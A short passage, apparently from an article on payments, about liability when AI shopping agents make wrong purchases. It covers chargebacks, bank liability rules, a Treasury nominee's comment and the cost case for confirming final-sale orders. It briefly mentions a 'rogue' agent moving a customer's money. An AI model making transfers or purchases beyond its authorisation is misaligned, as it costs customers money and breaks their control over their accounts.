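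Chargebacks can't yet put the loss on the agent's provider, because they move money only between the customer, the card issuer, the shop and the shop's bank. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers, which could put losses on the provider by contract. The American government has not taken a position. Asked in November who should be responsible for a rogue agent's transfer, a Treasury nominee cited "a lot of unanswered questions", according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

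If providers had to pay for wrong purchases, one error in every 100 purchases of $120 final-sale goods would cost them an average of $1.20 per purchase. Asking customers to confirm these orders would save a provider 96 cents per order, so it would have good reason to ask a customer before buying final-sale trail shoes.
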